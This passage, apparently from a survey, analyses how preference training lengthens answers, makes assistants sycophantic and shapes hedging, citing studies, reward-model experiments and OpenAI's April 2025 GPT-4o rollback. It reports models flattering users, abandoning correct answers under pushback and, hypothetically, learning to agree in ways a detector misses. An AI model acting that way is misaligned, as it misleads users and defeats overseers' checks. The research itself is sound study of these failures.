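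The derivation proves less than it seems to. Training changes a response's probability only through the network's parameters, and a change in the parameters moves that probability in proportion to its current value. This exactly cancels the ratio. Measured in log-probabilities, the loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal strength, whatever their lengths. The point about the number of tokens remains, but it applies in both directions, since a long rejected response also has more tokens to push down. When the data have no length gap, the arithmetic lengthens answers only if pushing up long responses lengthens answers more than pushing down long responses shortens them.

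Liu and colleagues have some experimental evidence that long rejected responses do not teach a model to be brief. Their remedy for verbosity, LD-DPO, takes the part of the longer response that extends past the end of the shorter one and multiplies its log-probabilities by a factor between 0 and 1. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, ordinary DPO produced answers averaging 393 tokens on AlpacaEval 2. Discounting the excess whichever response was longer reduced the average to 308. Discounting it only when the rejected response was longer reduced it to 351, but if long rejected responses had been teaching the model to be brief, this should have made its answers longer.

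One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a response also lowers the probability of the token that ends it. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, report an extreme case in which lowering the probability of one group of answers suppressed this token, and the model repeated itself endlessly until they left the token out of the calculation.

### Length in RLHF

RLHF can separate a learned preference for length from the effect of DPO's sum over tokens. A reward model gives the whole response a single score, so a long response gains no advantage from having more terms to add up. If RLHF still makes responses longer, something other than that sum must be the cause.

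In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that outputs got longer when they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by votes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response in the preference data, tokens | 169 | 236 | 45 |
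| Model before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Model after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The first row averages chosen and rejected responses together, so the chosen ones alone are probably a little longer. Even so, the WebGPT model went from well below the data's average length to 36% above it, and the RLCD model ended at twice the average. The Stack model was already close to its length limit, so its responses could not get much longer.

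For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers.

They then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, somewhat longer than the model's usual answers. Simulated annotators, which are language models standing in for people, preferred the results to the original model's answers 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On Stack and RLCD, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one. The annotators may favor length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave longer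 text than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time.

The reward models turned the labels' mild tendency to favor longer responses into a strong one. On WebGPT, the longer response was preferred 55.7% of the time, but among eight answers to the same question, reward had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. When a reward model confidently contradicted a label, it usually scored the longer response higher.

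Balancing the data so that chosen responses were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, and by equal amounts, had mixed results. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, PPO then shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. This would be expected if the reward model had learned its preference for length from the length gap. On RLCD, however, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 and answers still grew to 82 tokens, so that reward model's preference for long responses must have had another source. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance.

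Strengthening the penalty for diverging from the starting model did not reliably shorten answers either. Tripling the penalty's weight cut the WebGPT model's answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the RLCD model's answers stayed about the same length.

### Larger models, smaller increases

The doubling that Park and colleagues saw has not been typical since. Liu and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.1. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, counts an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from each response.

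| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | Park's penalty | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, lightly fine-tuned | 220 | 266 | 246 | 259 | 198 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 471 | 484 | 461 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, lightly fine-tuned | 167 | 235 | 194 | 200 | 155 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 374 | 368 | 318 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, lightly fine-tuned | 173 | 204 | 181 | 187 | 168 | 155 |
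| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 430 | 399 | 365 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, by 8% to 41%. This is an overshoot only if the answers end up longer than the preferred responses in the training data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that the chosen responses in a standard version of UltraFeedback average 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235. The three lightly fine-tuned models started below the chosen average and were still below it after DPO, while the three chat models started above it and moved further above it. The comparison is rough because the prompts and token-counting methods differ, but it suggests that only the chat models overshot.

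The increases are also far smaller than the gap divided by beta, which would be about 340 tokens. These runs made a single pass through the data at a low learning rate, so they probably stopped well short of the optimum.

SimPO and SamPO remove the advantage that long responses get from having more tokens to add up. Both reduced the increase in length in every case, but SimPO left between 26% and 89% of it, and SamPO between 41% and 91%. The advantage therefore seems to cause only part of the increase, and how much varies from model to model. SimPO also changes other things, so its reductions may not come entirely from removing this advantage.

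### Models that did not get longer

Some models write shorter answers after DPO, though the effect can vary with the questions. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the length of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers fell from 359 to 321 tokens on MT-Bench but rose on AlpacaEval 2.

Huang and colleagues tested DPO versions of two models, released by other researchers in 2024, on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. After DPO, answers from one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fell from 580 tokens to 533. Its training pairs came from its own responses, ranked by a reward model, and the chosen responses were slightly shorter than the rejected ones, at 357 tokens against 366. When Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model on UltraFeedback, where chosen responses are longer than rejected ones, its Arena-Hard answers grew from 470 tokens to 560. In both cases, answer length moved toward that of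 the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones, as expected if the model learns length from the data. Other settings differed between the two runs, as the different starting lengths show, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The other model, a lightly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, wrote shorter answers after DPO training on UltraFeedback, even though the preferred responses in its training data were on average 34 tokens longer than the rejected ones. Its average answer fell from 1,254 tokens to 921. A similar model averages 167 tokens on AlpacaEval 2, so this one may often have failed to stop before the 2,048-token limit. DPO may have shortened its answers mainly by teaching it to end them.

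Relabeling the same responses shows the effect of the labels more cleanly. Geng and colleagues paired responses from larger and smaller models and normally chose the winners by model size. When they had GPT-4o choose the winners instead, the model trained on its choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on size-based labels. Only the labels differed, so they account for the extra length, and Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is GPT-4o's known bias toward longer responses.

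Lu and colleagues built the data for an even more direct test. They extracted two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response is always longer and one in which it is always shorter, and used them to show that the implicit reward depends on which response is longer. If a model's answers grew longer after training on the first set and shorter by a similar amount after training on the second, the model would be learning from the length gap between chosen and rejected responses. If they grew longer after training on the first set but barely shortened after training on the second, Liu and colleagues would be right about the asymmetry.

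### Planted and real preferences for length

Preference data that strongly favors longer responses can have only a modest effect on a model's verbosity. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data to which they had added pairs with much longer chosen responses. When these pairs made up 30% of the data, 57% of the DPO model's answers were longer than the fine-tuned model's. Raising the proportion to 50% increased that share to 61% and the average answer length from 407 tokens to 418. The same change increased IPO's average more, from 372 tokens to 426, so the fixed target for the margin in IPO's loss did not also control length.

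*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 real annotators made each judgment. Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers of both a 0.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. Adding a term to the loss for each annotator's bias toward long responses removed about half of the lengthening without lowering the judged quality of the answers. The term is much like the penalty from Park and colleagues, except that its size is learned during training.

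They also prove that when every annotator favors long responses, no such method can determine from the votes whether long responses are really better or the annotators merely share a bias. Raising the value of length and lowering everyone's bias by the same amount changes no predicted vote. Somebody has to decide which it is, and moving an amount $c$ from the bias to the value of length multiplies the odds of a long response by $e^{c/\beta}$, a factor of about 150 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.5. A preference dataset can therefore show that a model's responses are longer than the chosen ones, but not that they are longer than people want.

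### Dividing by length

Developers now often train with the length-normalized DPO loss from the bold-sections experiment, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, used this loss for models including Apertus, OLMo 2 and SmolLM. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a recent small model, uses it with a beta of 5 and says that it removes the bias caused by summing over tokens.

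It does remove that bias, but a model can still learn to write more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of ending its answer at each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. The table compares two changes training might make: raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01, or halving the chance of stopping, which doubles the average length.

| Change | Log ratio of a 200-token response | Log ratio of a 100-token response | Per token, 200-token response | Per token, 100-token response |
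|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token more likely | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Later stopping | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.0015 | −0.0019 |

In the first case, dividing by length makes the two responses equal, as intended. In the second, the longer response is still ahead, so if the chosen responses tend to be longer, stopping later still lowers the normalized loss. SimPO, which also averages over tokens, likewise reduced the lengthening without ending it. Curci and colleagues say only that normalization alleviates the problem. Normalization also does not stop other features from growing unchecked, as the bold-sections experiment showed.

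Normalization can also make a model perform worse. When Huang and colleagues added it to their variant of DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 52% to 45%.

Developers can also control length through the data. In the unfiltered pairs for *Olmo 3*, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta learning pairs. Controlling for length during DPO made the model's answers substantially shorter. The developers accepted some loss of benchmark performance, and found that the more concise model could be a better starting point for later reinforcement learning.

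## Sycophancy in preference data, reward models and deployed assistants

Counting tokens measures verbosity, but counting how often a model agrees doesn't measure sycophancy, because the user is sometimes right. Researchers need prompts in which the user is wrong, and a judge to assess how each response handles the error. They have mostly studied preference labels, reward models and finished assistants separately, so tracing sycophancy from one to the next requires combining results from different studies.

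### How much labelers favor agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression trained on these comparisons predicted the labeler's choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

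Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response won, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response that agreed with the user and was otherwise equal won at most about 56% of the time.

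Even a 56% preference for agreement could matter a lot at the optimum of the training objective. It corresponds to a score lead of 0.24, which multiplies the odds of agreement by 11 when beta is 0.1. If labelers favored agreement just as much when the user was wrong, a model that agreed with mistaken users 10% of the time would end up doing so 55% of the time.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked that condition in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used three datasets of human judgments, selecting conversations in which the user made a claim. A judge model rated how agreeable each response was and assessed whether the claim was valid. The margins below are the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

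| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The rest were ties. Excluding them, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Labelers in HH-RLHF favored agreement mostly where it was appropriate, while those in Chatbot Arena favored it most on the moral claims where agreement was inappropriate.

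The choice of labelers may explain part of this. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share the mistake that the answer should correct. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd workers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The difference on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

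Labelers may also be rewarding tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and dispreferred responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred ones contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another influence, the labeler's state of mind. Someone who has spent hours on distressing material might start to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. They write the recorded preference as an average over states $s$:

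$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Collecting more labels averages the effect away if labelers' states vary around a stable center, but not if the same working conditions push most labelers in the same direction. In that case, agreement between labelers won't reveal the problem. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and makes no claim about how any particular model was trained.

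### Optimizing against Claude 2's preference model

Sharma and colleagues also measured how optimizing against a preference model (another name for a reward model) affects three kinds of sycophancy. *Feedback* sycophancy is praising a text more when the user likes it. *Answer* sycophancy is shifting an answer toward the user's guess. *Mimicry* is repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

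One experiment used best-of-N sampling, which generated up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that scored highest under the preference model from Claude 2's training. Other experiments tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, along with a 52-billion-parameter model trained with a different preference model.

| Kind | Best-of-N | Claude 2, reinforcement learning | 52B model, reinforcement learning |
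|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | no reported fall | rose | rose |
| Answer | fell | no reported rise | rose |
| Mimicry | fell | rose | no clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose in both reinforcement learning runs. Mimicry fell in one experiment with Claude 2's preference model and rose in the other, so the preference model alone did not determine whether mimicry rose or fell. The two experiments used different starting models, prompts and optimization methods.

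A fall in sycophancy also doesn't mean that the preference model detected it well. When the researchers began each conversation with a request for truthful answers before scoring it, best-of-N consistently selected less sycophantic responses than it did with the ordinary scores.

In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a persuasive response endorsing the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the correction gave no explanation, while the sycophantic response was the one another preference model rated best out of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred these fuller corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

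### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem about when this kind of optimization increases a behavior. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $g(y)$ be 1 if the response agrees with it and 0 if not. For the optimal model $\pi^*$, which reweights the reference model's responses exponentially by score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

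In words, the change in the rate of agreement is the covariance between agreement and the exponentiated score among the reference model's own responses, divided by the average exponentiated score. The denominator is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive. (The paper writes $e^{\beta r}$, because its beta is the inverse of the usual one. There, a larger beta means stronger optimization.)

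Suppose the reference model can give only two answers. It agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. The agreeing answer scores 0.2 and the correction scores 0, so 55% of labelers prefer the agreeing answer. At a beta of 0.1, the exponentiated scores are $e^2 = 7.39$ and 1, with an average of $0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.28$. The covariance between agreement and the exponentiated score is $0.2 \times 7.39 - 0.2 \times 2.28 = 1.02$. Dividing this by the average gives a change of 0.45, so agreement rises from 20% to 65%.

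With the scores the other way around, the same calculation takes agreement from 20% to 3%. The table repeats it for other starting rates.

| Agreement before training | After, agreeing answer leads by 0.2 | After, correction leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 65% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 93% |

Very little changes when the reference model is nearly certain to correct the user. With only two kinds of response, the covariance equals

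$$p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $p$ is the reference model's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average exponentiated scores of agreeing and correcting responses. If $p$ is zero, there is no agreeing response for the reward to favor, and nothing changes.

But near-certainty protects only against small differences in score. If the agreeing answer scored one point higher, the optimum at a beta of 0.1 would raise the rate of agreeing answers from 0.1% to 96%. Training might never reach that optimum, because the model would rarely produce an agreeing answer to reinforce.

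The average score of each kind of response predicts whether training will make it more or less common only when optimization is weak. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine-tenths of the corrections score 0 and the other tenth score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at a beta of 2 training makes agreement more common. At a beta of 0.1, where optimization is stronger, training nearly eliminates agreement because it heavily favors the few corrections that score 3. This kind of reversal could be one reason mimicry moved in different directions in Anthropic's two experiments.

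The paper then traces the score difference back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreeing responses have the higher average score exactly when the labelers' log-odds, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, favor them. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. For example, if nine-tenths of them beat a correction 60% of the time and the other tenth do so only 1% of the time, they win 54% of comparisons, but their log-odds average −0.09.

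### Testing the prediction

To see how often real rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's guess ("I think the answer is...") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

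Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The figures were similar across the three reward models, and this happened slightly more often with challenges than with guesses.

They then split the prompts by which kind of response scored higher and ran best-of-N on a separate model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. This result was not guaranteed, because the scores used to split the prompts came from responses that a different model wrote under special instructions. Still, the same reward model was used to split the prompts and to select the responses, so the test mainly confirms that its preference carries over to ordinary responses.

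The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The two sets of instructions probably changed the tone and length of the responses as well as the position they took, and the researchers did not control for this. A reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging language would therefore appear to favor agreement.

To change the reward, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges applying them tended to favor sycophantic answers. They had a language model write two sets of grading instructions for each value, one emphasizing it and the other emphasizing its opposite. They used a judge following each set to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning.

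After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when the judge emphasized the value, 36.9% when it emphasized the opposite, and 37.9% when it was neutral. The gap between the first two rates grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000. With 20 values picked at random, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

Both experiments suggest that contrastive training does not automatically produce sycophancy. Training strengthens whatever preference the reward contains, so it reduces sycophancy if the reward favors correcting the user. Swapping the Olmo 3 labels also reduced sycophancy under DPO. Extrapolation may still determine how far a model moves, but only if there is a preference to extrapolate from.

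### A penalty on agreement

The theorem also suggests a remedy. Shapira and colleagues ask which model stays closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum without being more sycophantic than the reference model. The answer is the model one gets by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\mathrm{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, g(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

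In the two-answer example, $\lambda$ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the agreeing answer's lead and returns agreement to 20%. If the reward already favors correction, the penalty is zero. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a version with one penalty for all prompts, which holds sycophancy steady on average.

Nobody appears to have tested this exact penalty in training. The paper cites Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. A developer would also need a detector for responses that endorse a false belief, even by implication, and a model in training might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The penalty only stops sycophancy from increasing, so it would not remove sycophancy already present in the reference model.

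### More sycophantic than the chosen responses?

The theorem compares the trained model with the reference model, but overshoot here means agreeing with the user more often than the chosen responses do. In the two-answer example, if the reference model writes both responses in every pair, 32% of pairs contain one agreeing answer and one correction, and labelers pick the agreeing answer in 55% of those. The chosen responses then agree with the user 21.6% of the time, while the trained model does so 65% of the time. So a slight preference for agreement should produce a large overshoot if training reaches the optimum.

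None of the studies described here makes this comparison with a real model. Sharma and colleagues analyzed both preference data and trained models, but used different measures and prompts for each. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rated the chosen responses in three datasets without training a model on them. Blank and colleagues compared DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen responses, not with the model that wrote them.

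Olmo 3 would be a convenient case for the missing test. Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses in Olmo 3's delta learning pairs, so a researcher could test both models with the same questions and pushback. If the Olmo model abandons far more correct answers after DPO than Qwen3 32B does, it has gone past the behavior of the model that generated its preferred responses.

Several studies show how sycophancy changes between training stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three tests on three open models. The *rebuttal* test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly forceful objections, the *opinion* test measures how often it sides with the user's stated views, and the *advice* test measures how often it validates or defers to people who ask for personal guidance.

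| Test | Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
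| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The largest increase, almost 12 points in Olmo 3's opinion score, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests at the preference stage. Blank and colleagues also found an increase at this stage, but a much larger one. They saw the rate of abandoned answers rise from 12% to 35%, which multiplies the odds by four. In the rebuttal test, the rate rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.15, so the higher starting point doesn't explain the difference. The type of pressure might, because the objections in the rebuttal test escalate to invented justifications and citations, which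 may persuade a model that would have held firm against simple disagreement. SmolLM3 learned from similar delta learning pairs with a different loss and did not become more sycophantic, so the pairs alone don't determine the result.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* how much the type of pressure matters. They measured how far a user's claim shifted the probabilities that 13 versions of open models gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. Counting changed answers mixes up how easily a model is swayed with how sure it was to begin with. For example, a claim that reduces the correct answer's lead over a wrong one by 2 in log-odds would change the answer of a model that started with a lead of 1, but not of a model that started with a lead of 3.

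Every model trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. When a user simply objected, these models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training changed its answers more often, at every level of certainty. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned high-certainty answers about as often as low-certainty ones.

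This makes the theorem's result about certainty less reassuring, because the result concerns how likely the reference model is to agree after the user pushes back. A model can be almost certain of an answer when asked directly and still be quite likely to abandon it when challenged, and preference training can amplify that tendency.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. It began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

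By Sunday, the company had enough evidence to change the model's system prompt as a temporary fix. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, the following week, OpenAI said it had relied on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

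A made-up example shows how this could happen unintentionally. An agreeing answer scores 0.3 points lower than a correction on the primary signal but 0.5 points higher in user ratings. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and the rest on user ratings, the agreeing answer scores 0.14 points lower overall. With equal weights, it scores 0.10 points higher. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and beta is 0.1, the first weighting lowers agreement to 6%, while the second raises it to 40%.

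User ratings are also likely to favor agreement, since the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer. In a trial before OpenAI launched the new model, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went with the users' reaction.

The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can please people in the short term while going further than they or its developer want, but it is poor evidence of overshoot. OpenAI made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and neither account reports results from removing them one at a time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also apply to single responses, so the new signal did not necessarily involve preference pairs. Without knowing how sycophantic the highly rated responses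 were, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model copied their sycophancy or exaggerated it.

### Assistants in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though none is still among the newest. Each of the 3,298 test messages contained a claim that called for correction or qualification. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, which makes it hard to regard sycophancy as an unavoidable result of training on human preferences.

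On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to being corrected.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message made all 14 models more sycophantic, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. OpenAI had also noticed that stored memories could make sycophancy worse in some cases. Adding a profile involves no training, so an assistant can be more sycophantic in use than any measurement at the end of training would suggest.

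The product through which people reach a model can also affect how sycophantic its answers are. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from chat apps with answers from the programming interfaces that developers use, on posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Studies of deployed assistants therefore measure the combined effect of training, stored context and product settings. To attribute any of that effect to preference pairs, a researcher has to study models whose training data and intermediate versions are public.

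## Hedging, where preference data pull in both directions

Labelers usually favor longer and more agreeable responses, so exaggerating those preferences should make a model's responses too long and too agreeable. Hedging is a useful test because labelers seem to dislike it in answers about facts and reward it in answers about risks. If training exaggerates the differences between preferred and rejected responses, a model should express too little doubt about facts and give too many warnings about risks. An explanation that works in only one direction, such as longer answers having more room for caveats, could not account for both.

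The word "hedging" covers at least three habits: stated uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott"), protective caveats (warnings and disclaimers, such as advice to consult a professional), and noncommittal answers, which avoid taking a position or saying anything specific. These can occur separately. For example, "Aspirin definitely thins the blood, but ask your doctor first" has a caveat but no stated uncertainty. Refusals of harmless requests often come from the same training for caution, but they are not hedging.

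Preference data can encourage or discourage hedging, depending on the prompt. A confident answer to an ordinary question tends to sound more useful. For dangerous requests, Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* explains that the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. Developers can also prefer the compliant response for borderline prompts, such as a question about killing (stopping) a Python process.

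The prediction assumes that a model can separate doubt about facts from warnings about harm. If it learned only a general level of caution, the preference data for the two would partly cancel out, much as peak shift disappears when there is an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one.

### Labelers' dislike of uncertain wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets, including WebGPT and HH-RLHF. Uncertain wording appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic certainty was also slightly rarer in the chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. Labelers therefore slightly preferred plain statements to both uncertain and emphatic ones.

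The gap in uncertain wording is only about half a percentage point, but it could have a large effect at the optimum of the training objective. If one model had written all the texts, these rates would mean that a response with uncertain wording beat one without it 47% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the share of answers with such wording would then fall from 4.7% to 1.5%, well below the rate in the chosen texts.

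Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model trained on these datasets, using questions about capital cities and responses built from common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 5.9-point lead means 99.7% of labelers would pick the plain statement over the uncertain one. The choices in the training data imply a figure closer to 53%.

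That mismatch is in the size of the scores and not just their order, which suggests that the reward model exaggerated the labelers' preference. But the test responses contained little besides the phrase itself, whereas a hedge in the training data is usually a few words in a longer text. The reward model may instead have scored these unfamiliar fragments badly.

Newer reward models also penalize expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added one to answers to multiple-choice questions and scored the answers with five reward models, four of them recent. When a correct answer included the hedge, the models ranked it above a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. On school math, the four recent models scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one between 53% and 75% of the time.

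The recent models mostly penalized hedging even when the answer was wrong and doubt was appropriate. On the math questions, a hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer stated confidently less than 6% of the time. The main exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version of wrong answers higher 63% of the time on one set of factual questions. Fein and colleagues did not compare these preferences with the choices in each model's training data, so the strong penalty for hedging may reflect that data without exaggerating it.

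Labelers' preferences may also differ from what helps them as users. Zhou and colleagues devised a game in which people saw obscure questions about capitals and only the opening words of an AI's answers, then decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time and looked up about 90% of the uncertain ones, so they took an unhedged answer as a confident one.

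In other versions of the game, people saw full answers and learned from feedback over 50 rounds. When the AI's wording matched its accuracy, they chose correctly 97% of the time. In another version, the AI was confidently wrong five times during the first 20 rounds. People chose correctly in 76% of the unreliable rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although the AI's wording was accurate again by then. When the AI was instead needlessly doubtful five times, people chose correctly in 66% of the unreliable rounds and 98% of the later ones. Overconfidence did more lasting damage, although needless doubt led to more mistakes at first. A model that copied labelers' preference for plain statements could therefore hedge less than its users need, without overshooting the chosen responses.

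### Stated confidence after training

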